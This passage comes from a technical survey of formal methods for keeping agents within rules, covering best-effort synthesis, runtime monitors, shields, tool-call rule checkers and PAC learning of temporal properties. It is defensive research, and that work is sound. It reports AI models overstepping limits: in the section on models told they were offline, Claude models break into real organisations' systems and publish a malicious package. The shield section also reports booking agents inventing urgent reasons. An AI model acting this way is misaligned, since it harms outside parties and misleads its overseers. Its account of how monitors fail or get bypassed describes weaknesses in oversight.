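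Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, address both defects. In their example, a vacuum-cleaning robot must keep visiting every room, on the assumption that every door keeps opening. If one door stays shut, the plain implication lets the robot stop cleaning. The robot can also make the assumption false itself by parking where it blocks a door. Krishna and colleagues compute in advance one strategy for each subset of the assumptions. Each strategy leaves the environment able to meet all the assumptions, and achieves as many guarantees as possible if only that subset holds. While the robot runs, it estimates which doors still open and chooses among the strategies at random, with probabilities based on those estimates. In their benchmarks, the method settled on the right strategy within a few hundred steps.

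The proof that it settles also requires that the robot's movements not affect which doors keep opening, as long as it blocks none of them, and that there be some limit on the time between openings. The result also concerns the long run. A robot that spends its first hundred steps on the wrong strategy has lost little, because it can visit the rooms later. A deletion can't be undone, so an agent could learn this way only if every strategy in its library obeyed the rule.

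### Best-effort strategies

An ordinary algorithm returns nothing when the task is unrealizable. The agent still has to do something, and some losing strategies are plainly better than others. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2021), in *Best-Effort Synthesis*, compare them by *dominance*, an idea from game theory that Marco Faella had applied to such games. An agent strategy σ₁ **dominates** σ₂ for a task under an assumption Env if, for every environment strategy that enforces Env,

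if σ₂ meets the task against it, then so does σ₁.

σ₁ *strictly* dominates σ₂ if, also, σ₁ succeeds and σ₂ fails against at least one such environment strategy. A strategy is **best-effort** if no other strategy strictly dominates it.

Aminof and colleagues prove that a best-effort strategy always exists, and that if any strategy enforces the task under the assumption, every best-effort strategy enforces it too. Finding a best-effort strategy takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, the same as ordinary synthesis. Their algorithm uses a winning strategy wherever one exists. Elsewhere it uses a strategy that would succeed if the environment cooperated in a way the assumption allows.

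When no winning strategy exists, a best-effort strategy still provides a guarantee after every history that can arise. If the agent can still ensure success, the strategy ensures it. If success is only possible, the strategy keeps it possible, with no guarantee of how likely it is.

For the full deletion task with no assumption, *ask first* is a best-effort strategy. Before an approval, success is possible but not certain, and *ask first* keeps it possible by not deleting. After an approval, it deletes and succeeds. An agent that ignores a late approval is not following a best-effort strategy, because deleting would then guarantee success. The repaired task did not exclude this behaviour.

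However, an agent that silently waits for approval and then deletes is also following a best-effort strategy. One possible reviewer approves only if nobody asks, and dominance gives that reviewer the same weight as one who approves on request. To rank asking above waiting, the designer has to add information, such as the assumption that the reviewer eventually approves if asked. Under that assumption, *ask first* wins, so every best-effort strategy must win too.

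Requiring a best effort under an assumption leaves the original problem in place. The definition compares strategies only against environments that enforce the assumption, and Aminof and colleagues note that a best-effort strategy has no obligations once the environment has violated it. An agent that makes a best effort under the prompt-approval assumption may therefore still delete everything after a missed deadline. One solution is to require a best effort under several assumptions at once, including weaker ones that still hold when the first is violated. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing Best-effort Strategies under Multiple Environment Specifications*, solve this problem even for assumptions that contradict each other. In the deletion example, *ask first* already meets this requirement because it wins under prompt approval and is also a best-effort strategy when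 nothing is assumed about the environment.

When a task combines a rule with a goal, a best-effort strategy may break the rule once the goal is out of reach. Suppose again that the agent may not delete after round 10, and the reviewer has refused throughout the first nine rounds. The agent can no longer complete the task, so every strategy counts as equally good, including one that deletes the whole database in round 10. To prevent this, the agent must first be restricted to strategies that enforce the rule, and then choose one of those that does its best for the goal. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses a similar two-stage method for models in which the probabilities of events are known only within bounds. It first finds the policies with the best worst case, then uses dominance to choose among them.

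Here it also matters whether an assumption restricts strategies or behaviours. Aminof and colleagues imagine the *Star Wars* droid C-3PO loading boxes at a space port where, under the known rules, any droid that stops work while boxes are waiting is dismantled. He wants to avoid this until he is rescued, so his best effort under those rules is to keep loading. If the algorithm seeks a best effort for the implication, idleness becomes acceptable, because an idle droid does better than a working one in some imaginary port where these rules don't hold. The algorithm can then return a strategy that is certain to get him dismantled in the real port.

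The definition also applies to groups. In their work on business processes, De Giacomo and colleagues apply dominance to a whole combination of strategies, one for each agent. A group can then make a joint best effort when it can't guarantee that all its members reach their goals.

### Models that were told they were offline

A false assumption can also remove a restraint on language-model agents, even though they don't follow strategies computed from formulas. In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, on four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and the prompts didn't list which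 systems were in scope. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. In July, Anthropic had attributed the first three incidents mainly to operational failure, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that description and that they were reckless in pursuing the task. When researchers showed the outputs from the Mythos 5 incident one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly said so in about 1% of its steps during the incident.

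A rule limiting the models to named machines would have applied whether or not the network was real, just as the deletion rule applies whether or not the reviewer is punctual. But writing such a rule into a prompt doesn't enforce it. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with a reminder of this kind, the model stopped in 90% of cases if the reminder came last and in 40% if three of the model's own turns came after it.

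### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes making proofs central to the safety of advanced AI. In its approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began funding similar work in a programme that Dalrymple led.

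The world model serves as the environment assumption, so the obvious objection is that the guarantee is no better than the world model. A proof that an AI system can't harm anyone from inside an isolated network is worth little if the network isn't isolated.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can be conservative, allowing for any outcome its builders can't rule out. The system can also compare the model's predictions with what it observes, and switch to a safe fallback when they disagree. In the terms used here, the first measure weakens the assumption and the second specifies what happens after a breach.

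A model that allows for more outcomes leaves fewer tasks realizable. A fallback has to be safe even when the model is wrong, so its proof must rest on weaker assumptions than the model's. Such a fallback is easy to find for the deletion agent, because doing nothing is always permitted, but much harder to find for a vehicle already sliding on ice.

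## Checking and enforcing properties while an agent runs

A fallback helps only if something detects that the model has failed. A **monitor** is a program that reads each round as it happens and reports whether the prefix so far settles if the property holds. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) uses three verdicts. In this report's terms, a monitor reports *satisfied* after a good prefix, *violated* after a bad prefix, and *undecided* after any other. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) prove that the first two verdicts are permanent.

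### What a finite observation can settle

For the unlawful behaviour in the deletion example, the verdicts are:

| | Round 1: {r, a} | Round 2: {d} | Round 3: {d} | Round 4: ∅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | undecided | undecided | violated | violated |
| Goal | undecided | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Full task | undecided | undecided | violated | violated |

A monitor can refute the rule but never confirm it, because an agent that has complied for a thousand rounds may still break it in the next. The monitor can confirm the goal once a deletion happens, but it can never refute the goal, because a deletion may still come later. The same limits apply to other safety and reachability properties, except those that have both good and bad prefixes. For example, "no deletion in the first ten rounds" is a safety property that a monitor can confirm after round 10.

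The full task has no good prefixes, so an agent that does everything right gets the verdict "undecided" forever, and so does an agent that obtains approval and then sits idle. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a scheme that splits "undecided" in two. A safety property that the agent hasn't yet violated is *presumably true*, and a reachability property that it hasn't yet satisfied is *presumably false*. If we use the running verdict χ in the same way for the deletion task, the agent that does everything right moves from presumably false to presumably true when it deletes, while the idle agent stays at presumably false.

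### Properties that no prefix decides

A monitor for "approval infinitely often" always reports "undecided", because the reviewer can always start or stop approving. Amjad and colleagues reach the same conclusion about "every request is eventually acknowledged".

A prefix is *ugly* if neither it nor any continuation of it is good or bad, so a monitor can stop watching once it sees one. Classically, a property is **monitorable** if it has no ugly prefixes. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* also discusses weak monitorability, which is meant for properties that are worth monitoring despite having ugly prefixes. One such property is "the agent makes a request in round 1, and the reviewer approves infinitely often". The monitor reports a violation at once if the agent makes no request in round 1, but it can never reach a verdict if the agent does make one.

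Every obligation property is monitorable, a known result that *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) restates. An obligation property is made up of safety and reachability properties, and any prefix can be extended to settle these components one at a time. If some continuation violates a safety component, the prefix can be extended along it until the violation occurs. Otherwise, the component is already certain to hold. Similarly, if some continuation satisfies a reachability component, the prefix can be extended until the component is satisfied. Otherwise, it is already certain to fail. After finitely many extensions, every component has a verdict, and these determine the verdict for the whole property.

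Even when a property is monitorable, the monitor may never reach a verdict. Monitorability only means that a verdict remains possible. For example, the deletion rule combined with "approval infinitely often" is monitorable because an unlawful deletion can follow any prefix. But if the agent never makes an unlawful deletion and the reviewer stops approving for good, the combined property is violated and the monitor will never report the violation.

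Adding a deadline, as in "delete by round 10", makes a goal refutable, but an agent that would have succeeded in round 11 then fails. Kupferman points out that a fixed time limit often makes a requirement k-checkable, meaning that a monitor needs only the last k rounds. Any number of such monitors can share one record of those rounds, whereas monitors for other properties each need their own memory. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) extends the theory to clock time and computes the earliest time a verdict is possible, so there is no need to consult the monitor before then.

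The same reasoning applies to assumptions about the environment. If an agent should switch to a fallback when its reviewer fails, the designer has to assume something with a deadline, such as approval within a fixed time, because no monitor can refute the assumption that approval will come eventually. Even with a deadline, a monitor can't confirm the assumption, because a reviewer who has always met the deadline could still miss it later.

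The deletion rule needs its own monitor. A monitor for the implication Env → Task permanently reports "satisfied" once the reviewer misses a deadline, so it will never report any unapproved deletions that follow.

### Monitors that can only halt

A monitor that sees each move before it takes effect can also prevent violations. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that stop a system when its next step would violate a policy, as firewalls and operating-system kernels do. He showed that they can enforce only safety properties. His argument combines three limits on what such a monitor can do:

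- It sees only the current run, so its decision can't depend on what the system might have done in other runs. This excludes policies such as non-interference.
- It can't see the future. If a run would be unacceptable were it to end now, the monitor can't let it continue in the hope that a later step will put things right, because the system might stop before that step. So if the monitor rejects a prefix, the policy must reject every continuation too.
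- It has to reject an unacceptable run after finitely many steps.

Every run that the policy forbids therefore has a bad prefix, meaning one whose continuations are all forbidden, so the policy is a safety property.

Not every safety property can be enforced by halting the system. Suppose a policy limits how many seconds anyone may have to wait for a resource. This is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it by halting the system, because time keeps passing. If the limit is a number of execution steps instead, halting works, because a halted system takes no more steps. Rounds in the deletion example also keep passing after the agent halts, so halting it would break a rule that requires it to acknowledge approvals. No monitor on the agent can enforce prompt approval either, because it doesn't control the reviewer.

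Schneider also assumes that the system can't tamper with the monitor and that the monitor observes every relevant action. A rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the designer has found every way to send a message, some of which may be deep inside the system.

### Suppressing and inserting actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, gave monitors the added ability to suppress and insert actions. The monitor's output must always obey the policy, and a run that already obeys it must come out unchanged.

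Suppose every deletion must eventually be followed by an entry in an audit log. A run that ends between the deletion and the entry is unacceptable, so a monitor that can only halt the agent would have to do so before the deletion, even if the agent would have logged it next. A stronger monitor can report the deletion to the agent as done while holding it back, then carry out both actions when the agent writes the log entry. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

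This technique works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *renewal* properties, provided that doing nothing is acceptable and that the monitor can compute whether a finite run is acceptable. A property is a renewal property if an infinite run satisfies it exactly when infinitely many of the run's prefixes would be acceptable as complete runs. In the notation used here, this is ∀∃φ, where φ must be the test for whether a run may end at that point. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties.

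A monitor that holds back an agent's actions until all files are closed cannot correctly enforce "every open file is eventually closed" if there are at least two files. The agent can always open the next file before closing the previous one, so that at least one file is open at all times after the first is opened. This run is acceptable because each file is eventually closed, but the monitor would hold back the agent's actions forever.

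The requirement that doing nothing be acceptable also limits what these monitors achieve. They can't enforce ∃d, because an agent that never acts leaves them no actions to respond to. In the audit example, the monitor guarantees that no unlogged deletion takes effect, but not that any deletion does.

A monitor can't hold back or insert some actions. For example, it can't pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply. It also can't hold back the deletion agent's requests, because the reviewer has to receive them. If approvals need a signature and only the reviewer has the key, the monitor can't insert an approval either.

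### Shields

A **shield** replaces an agent's unsafe action with a safe one and lets the agent continue. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) cites papers from 2015 and 2018 for the idea. The 2018 paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, applied shields to agents that learn by trial and error.

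The designer first computes the winning region of the safety game. In each round, the agent proposes an action, and the shield checks whether every response by the environment would keep the game in that region. If so, the action goes ahead; otherwise the shield substitutes another that passes. The agent can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the guarantee depends only on the shield and the model of the environment.

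For the deletion rule, the shield blocks deletions when there is no unused approval and permits all other actions. On the possibly icy road, it makes the vehicle brake in cell 3, while braking is still certain to work.

Sometimes no shield exists, because the starting state is outside the winning region. An algorithm can then return a strategy with which the environment forces a violation, but such strategies can be hard to read. Rodríguez and colleagues look for the shortest explanation, in specifications that involve numbers as well as yes-or-no facts. In their example, the environment chooses an integer x in each round and the shield responds with an integer y, under two rules:

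- If x is less than 2, then y must be greater than 1 in the next round.
- If x is at least 2, then y must be less than x in the same round.

The environment plays 1 and then 2. In the second round, y must be an integer greater than 1 and less than 2, and no such integer exists. These two moves fully explain why the shield cannot meet this requirement, whatever it does.

To find such sequences, the method writes out the specification for k rounds and uses a solver to check whether some choice of the environment's values leads to a violation for every choice of the shield's values. The solver finds no such choice for k = 1 and returns 1, 2 for k = 2. Any sequence it finds proves that no shield exists. If it finds none, the environment may still be able to force a violation by reacting to the shield's moves, so the method can also search for explanations that include such reactions. In the deletion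 example, if one rule requires a deletion after each approval and another forbids it, the explanation is a single approval.

### Rules for tool calls

Software around a language model can check each tool call before it runs, which makes tool calls a natural place for a monitor. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small rule language for this. Each rule names a trigger (such as an action the agent is about to take), conditions to check, and a response. The response can be to stop, ask the user, carry out a preset action, or have the language model reconsider. The deletion rule would have "delete" as its trigger, "no unused approval" as its condition and "stop" as its response. The conditions are ordinary program code that can inspect the run so far, so a rule can depend on history, but the designer has to program the memory by hand.

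Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules, and also rules written by OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024:

| Test | Hand-written rules | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky programming instructions (750) | flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run | stopped 87% of risky code |
| Hazardous tasks for a household robot (250) | stopped all | caught 71% |
| Driving scenarios in which the vehicle broke the law (8) | stopped all violations | stopped 5 of 8 |

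The paper gives a figure of "over 90%" for code, but the rules flagged 333 of 422 programs, which is 79%. The difference comes mainly from two categories where the rules flagged nothing because, on inspection, the agent's programs didn't contain the flaw. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91%. Their weakest remaining result was for side-channel vulnerabilities, where they flagged 3 of 25 programs.

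The paper describes 95.56% as both the precision of o1's rules for the robot and the share of risky cases they stopped. The table uses the paper's recall figure of 70.96%, because recall is by definition the share of unsafe cases that the rules catch.

The hand-written rules reduced the share of safe tasks that the robot completed from 58.6% to 54.3%. There is no such figure for programming, but the researchers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs (about one in six) harmless and let them run. Checking the conditions took a few milliseconds, compared with about 25 seconds for an average programming run.

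These are test results, not proofs, and the researchers wrote the rules for the same kinds of risk that they tested. A rule also acts only on what its conditions detect. One of o1's rules failed to flag heating a kettle full of wine, and another banned all pouring, even to water a plant. *AgentSpec* doesn't compute a winning region, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent still has a safe move when a rule fires.

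Later systems state rules about the history in a formal language. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses the existing monitoring tool MonPoly to check rules such as "an irreversible action on an object requires a prior approval for that object". This rule resembles the deletion rule with separate approvals for each record, except that one approval covers any number of later actions on the object. *VIGIL* (2026) turns each decision into one query to a solver that can handle conditions on both the tools' arguments and the order of calls.

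### Authorizing an agent's own subgoals

Agents also change their plans while they work, and a new plan can break a rule even if each of its steps is permitted on its own. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, give the example of an agent diagnosing a failed software deployment. The agent may select unreviewed code and may direct users' traffic to the selected code, but it must record a review in between. A list of permitted actions can't express this rule, so their system checks each new subgoal before the agent can act on it. If the agent replaces its goal with "production responds" and drops the review, the system rejects the change before any traffic moves.

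The user approves a contract for the whole task. It lists the permitted sequences of actions, forbidden states, available resources, outstanding obligations and the condition for completion. A new subgoal must not allow any continuation that its parent goal excludes. The system checks each action again just before it takes effect. If the policy or the relevant facts have changed, the agent needs new authorization.

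Zhu and Wang prove two guarantees. *Prefix safety* means that every prefix of the agent's actions stays within the contract, whether or not the agent finishes. *Conditional completion* means that if the task closes, its completion condition holds. Conditional completion is a safety property, ∀(closed → goal met), so a monitor can enforce it, although it sounds like a reachability property. Neither guarantee implies that the agent will finish.

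The test used 48 pairs of workflows, each with a benign version and one that drifts outside the contract. The system stopped all 48 drifted versions and completed all 48 benign ones. A plain list of permitted actions let 33 of the drifted versions reach a forbidden state. A stronger alternative, which checked the full history and the planned continuation, prevented all forbidden states but allowed 11 other breaches, such as the use of extra resources or outdated authorization.

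These perfect scores show that the program implements its contracts correctly. The tests used scripted operations and no language model, so they don't measure how often the system would refuse something useful that a real agent proposed. The proofs also assume that every protected action passes through the system, that the action executed is the one checked, and that the model used in the proofs covers the actions' effects. The guarantee doesn't cover the translation of a user's request into a contract or whether the contract is a good one. An agent can also get stuck repeatedly making proposals the system rejects.

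### Shields that suggest a next step

An agent that learns only that its last call was forbidden may keep trying forbidden calls. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a shield that also recommends calls that make progress. Language models translate a written manual into LTL formulas and constraints on the tools' arguments. An algorithm builds a game from the formulas, then marks which calls in each state are unsafe and which bring the agent closer to meeting its obligations.

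In their example, an agent books business trips. It must check the distance first, may not book flights under 500 km, and may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. Without a shield, agents often invented an urgent reason or never booked anything. The shield blocks the call that ends the session until a booking has succeeded, which is again a safety rule about declaring the task complete. The shield doesn't guarantee a booking, because the agent can still ignore the advice and keep making safe but useless calls.

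In tests on three benchmarks covering eight domains, the shield raised small open models' compliance above that of unshielded proprietary models. The game-based check is deterministic, but its inputs are not fully reliable. A language model interprets the task and some of the tools' replies while the agent runs. Language models also generate the formulas, which Anand and colleagues accept once the formulas agree with a set of example runs labelled by another model. This agreement doesn't prove that the formulas capture every requirement in the manual.

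## Learning to meet a property in an unknown environment

Shields and synthesis algorithms need a model of what the environment can do. Without one, the agent has to learn by trial and error, and researchers usually treat the environment as random rather than adversarial.

A **Markov decision process** has finitely many states, one of which is the start, and finitely many actions. For each state s and action m, P(s′ | s, m) is the probability that the next state is s′. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It knows the states and actions but not the probabilities. It can take an action, observe the next state, and return to the start at any time.

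The agent's aim also changes, from enforcing a property to maximising its **probability of satisfaction**, the probability that the resulting behaviour has the property. Suppose the reviewer in the deletion example approves each request with probability 1/10. The probability of n refusals in a row is (9/10)ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so *ask first* completes the full task with probability 1. *Ask first* still doesn't enforce the task, but it fails only if the reviewer refuses forever, which has probability 0.

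A strategy (called a "policy" in the learning literature) may now randomise. If the property depends on history, the learner can combine the states of the process with those of the property's automaton, as synthesis algorithms do. The learner knows the formula, so it doesn't need to learn the automaton.

### What a learner should guarantee

A learner's samples can be unrepresentative, so we can't require it to always find the best strategy. The usual standard is **probably approximately correct** (PAC) learning. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. After N samples, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a strategy whose probability of satisfying the property is within ε of the best possible. N may depend on the formula and grow polynomially with the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε and 1/δ, but it must not depend on the transition probabilities,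 which are unknown.

Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* exactly which formulas meet this standard:

*An LTL formula is PAC-learnable in every environment if and only if some fixed round settles it.*

"Delete by round 10" is therefore learnable, while "delete at some time" and "never enter the trap" are not. The last two remain unlearnable even if the learner can sample from any state it chooses.

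The deletion rule has no deadline, but an agent can obey it in every environment without learning anything, because the rule concerns only the agent's own deletions and the approvals it has seen. The theorem matters for rules about effects the agent can't foresee, such as a rule against corrupting the database when the agent doesn't know which of two commands will corrupt it.

### Two worlds that look the same

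Suppose the agent must ask for approval in every round, either by form or by email. Usually nothing happens and it tries again. With a small probability p, something final happens, and what that is depends on which of two worlds the agent is in:

| | Form | Email |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | approval, with probability p | permanent loss of access, with probability p |
| World 2 | permanent loss of access, with probability p | approval, with probability p |

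The goal is to get an approval at some time. In either world, an agent that always uses the right channel succeeds with probability 1.

If the learner has N = 1,000 samples and p is 1/10,000, the probability that nothing happens in any of them is (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. The same is true for any N if p = 1/(10N). When nothing happens, the learner has no evidence about which world it is in but still has to choose a strategy.

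The final event comes at the same rate whichever channel the agent uses. If the agent is using the form at that moment, it succeeds in world 1 and fails in world 2. If it is using email, the outcomes are reversed. Any strategy's success probabilities in the two worlds therefore add up to 1, so in at least one world it succeeds with probability at most 1/2, even though the best strategy for that world succeeds with certainty.

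Choosing at random doesn't help. For any tolerance below 1/2, no single strategy is within that tolerance of the best in both worlds, so a learner that has seen nothing must fail at least half the time in one of them. The learner's overall failure probability in that world is at least about 45%.

Taking more samples helps with this p, but for any number of samples, some smaller p would require more. Yang and colleagues show that a learner needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. For δ = 0.1, that is about 1,600 if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. A learner that doesn't know p can't calculate this minimum.

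"Never lose access" fails for the same reason. Since the agent must keep asking, with probability 1 it eventually either gets an approval or loses access. So under each strategy, the probability of never losing access equals the probability of getting an approval.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to other formulas by changing what the states mean. If a formula doesn't express a reachability property, some behaviour satisfies it without ever having a good prefix. They can choose one that ends in a repeating loop, with a single continuation that makes the formula fail however many times the loop has run. While the agent waits, the process follows the loop. An approval keeps it in the loop for ever, and a loss of access leads to the failing continuation. The agent then satisfies the formula exactly when it gets an approval. If the formula doesn't express a safety property, the same construction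 works with success and failure swapped. The only formulas left express both kinds of property, and whether a behaviour satisfies one of these is always decided by a fixed round.

They also ran 15 combinations of existing reward schemes and learning algorithms on one of the two worlds, with p between 1/10 and 1/1,000, and on a grid world. As p fell in the first test, the algorithms needed more samples to come within 0.1 of the best strategy 90% of the time. The proof covers every algorithm, so these runs only illustrate it, but they show the effect at probabilities that aren't especially small.

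### Adding a deadline

A deadline makes the problem learnable because events that are unlikely to occur before it have little effect on the chance of success. Suppose the agent needs an approval within 100 rounds and p is again 1/10,000. Even the best strategy succeeds only about 1% of the time, so picking the wrong channel lowers the learner's chance of success by at most one percentage point. With a deadline of 100,000 rounds, the choice matters a great deal, but N may grow with the deadline, so the learner can take enough samples to see the event.

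The known upper bound on the number of samples grows with the third and fourth powers of the deadline. It can also be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, because the automaton can be that large.

Adding a deadline weakens a safety rule a lot. With either channel, the probability of avoiding a loss of access for 100 rounds is about 99% or more, so a learner with a tolerance of 1% may return either, even though one of them eventually leads to a loss of access with probability 1.

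### Knowing the smallest probability

The two-world argument needs p to be arbitrarily small, so it fails if the learner knows a positive lower bound p_min on the non-zero transition probabilities. With p_min = 1/1,000, for example, a final event that is possible happens within 2,995 attempts with probability at least 95%. A designer who wrote the simulator may know such a bound, but nobody knows one for a human reviewer.

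*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) relies on a slightly different quantity, the *ε-recurrence time*. This is the number of steps T after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the process has entered a set of states it will never leave and has visited every state in that set twice. By then the agent has seen enough to predict what happens from then on. The number of samples required is polynomial in T and the other parameters.

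T can be enormous, so this is not as good as it sounds. Perez and colleagues give an upper bound on T in terms of p_min, but it can be very loose. In the two-world example with p = 1/1,000 and ε = 0.05, T is about 3,000, while their bound is about 22 billion.

Their algorithm optimistically assumes that any action it hasn't tried often enough leads to success, so the strategy that looks best keeps trying such actions until the algorithm has good estimates for them. On a grid world with 12 combined states it took about 40 minutes, and the researchers never saw it return a strategy that wasn't optimal. They suspect it uses far more samples than it needs. An optimistic learner also enters traps to find out what they are, which is fine in a simulator but would need a shield if the records were real.

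When p_min is unknown, *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) has the learner guess a lower bound for it. In stage k, the learner assumes that p_min is at least 2⁻ᵏ, and also uses 2⁻ᵏ as its tolerance and failure probability. If p_min is 1/10,000, the assumption is correct from stage 14 onwards.

The tolerance eventually drops below the gap between the best strategy and the next best. This gap exists because the learner considers only strategies that depend only on the current state, and there are finitely many of those. From then on, any strategy within the tolerance is optimal. The failure probabilities of the stages have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. After some stage, the learner therefore returns only optimal strategies. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the learner cannot detect when it has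 reached that stage.

Palasamudram and colleagues tested the method on nine standard benchmarks. The learned strategies stopped improving at a median of stage 2, when the algorithm was still assuming that no probability was below 1/4. On a benchmark about philosophers who share forks, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the success probability began to converge only around stage 16. So the algorithm can find the right strategy long before its bounds provide evidence that the strategy is right. At least one benchmark doesn't test the method, because the best success probability listed for it is 0, which any strategy would match.

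### Checking a strategy from samples

Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, show that the obstacle to learning a strategy also applies to checking a given one. To certify that a strategy reaches its goal with probability 1, they give each state a non-negative rank. The rank must fall by at least some fixed amount per step, on average, until the strategy reaches the goal. Such ranks exist exactly when the strategy reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state.

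For *ask first*, a suitable certificate gives rank 2 to waiting for approval, 1 to holding an approval and 0 to having deleted. It is valid exactly when the reviewer has a non-zero probability of approving requests. A checker can't determine whether that probability is zero, even after a thousand refusals.

Akshay and colleagues also conclude that no learner can reliably *find* valid ranks, but their example doesn't prove this. It is a chain of three states with one rare step. Ranks of 2, 1 and 0 are valid whatever the non-zero probability of that step, so a learner could write them down without seeing it happen. A different example repairs the proof. Suppose a request starts with either the legal or the security reviewer, and one of them very rarely forwards it to the other, who very rarely approves it. The reviewer who forwards requests must have the higher rank, but the learner can't know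 which one that is until a request is forwarded or approved.

A learner that knows p_min can estimate the probabilities and use the expected number of steps to the goal as the rank. These ranks are valid in the real process if the total error in the estimates is less than 1/B, where B is the largest rank. The number of samples that guarantees this is exponential in the distance to the goal.

In tests on seven processes, the condition on the error held in only four, but the ranks were valid in all seven. In the most extreme case, a process with 100 states and a largest rank of about 10,667, the condition allowed a total error of less than 0.0001, but the ranks were still valid with an error of 0.01. The researchers produced these errors by altering the probabilities directly, so the tests don't show how many samples a learner would need.

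### Translating the property into rewards

Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise rewards, which are numbers attached to transitions. Usually they maximise a discounted sum, which multiplies the reward in round k by γᵏ⁻¹ for some discount factor γ below 1. PAC algorithms for this objective exist, so an obvious approach is to give the agent a reward of 1 for its first approval and apply a standard algorithm.

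Discounting is a problem because it favors speed. Suppose the agent can ask one of two reviewers for approval. The hasty reviewer approves immediately with probability 0.9 and otherwise refuses permanently. The patient reviewer approves each request with probability 0.001.

| | Probability of an approval at some time | Discounted value, γ = 0.99 | Discounted value, γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty reviewer | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
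| Patient reviewer | 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

With γ = 0.99 the agent prefers the wrong reviewer. Raising γ to 0.9999 corrects this, but if the patient reviewer approves only one request in 100,000, the discounted value drops back to 0.09. How close γ must be to 1 depends on probabilities the learner doesn't know.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for reachability and for safety, no single discounted reward leads to optimal strategies for all transition probabilities, even if the reward may depend on the whole history. They also prove, at about the same time as Yang and colleagues, that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications.

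A second obstacle concerns strategies that are only nearly optimal. Slight changes in the transition probabilities change discounted values only slightly, but the probability of staying safe forever can jump from 1 to 0 if the chance of an accident in each round rises from zero to one in a million. Alur and colleagues use this to show that even modifying the process step by step can't turn safety into discounted rewards while keeping nearly optimal strategies nearly optimal.

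One response is to accept discounting as the objective. In geometric LTL, which Littman and others proposed in 2017, each temporal operator expires after a random number of rounds. "Eventually approve" with an expiry rate of 0.1 means that the approval must come before a deadline that has a one-in-ten chance of arriving in each round. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) gives general conditions under which an objective is learnable, and uses them to settle whether three objectives from the literature are learnable. Roughly, an objective is continuous if two behaviours that agree for long enough get nearly the same value. A yes-or-no property is continuous only if its answer is always known by some fixed round, so the result is consistent with the earlier theorem. However, discounting changes the objective, and an agent may still choose the hasty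 reviewer under the new one.

Using the long-run average reward avoids the bias towards speed. If the agent receives 1 in every round after its first approval, its average reward approaches 1 if it ever gets an approval and is 0 otherwise. The expected average therefore equals the probability of ever getting an approval. Alur and colleagues gave translations of this kind for reachability and safety, and left open whether one exists for all of LTL.

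Le and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, showed that any ω-regular objective can be translated into average rewards so that a policy that is optimal for the rewards is also optimal for the objective. The rewards need a finite memory because a single event doesn't affect a long-run average. Without memory, no reward could distinguish an agent that visits a petrol station exactly once from one that never does.

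The translation doesn't make the objective PAC-learnable, because average rewards aren't PAC-learnable either. In the two-world example, the learner still hasn't seen anything. Le and colleagues prove only that a learner succeeds in the limit if it solves a series of discounted problems with γ approaching 1. According to Palasamudram and colleagues, they did not implement the method, and its discount factors don't indicate when good strategies will appear.

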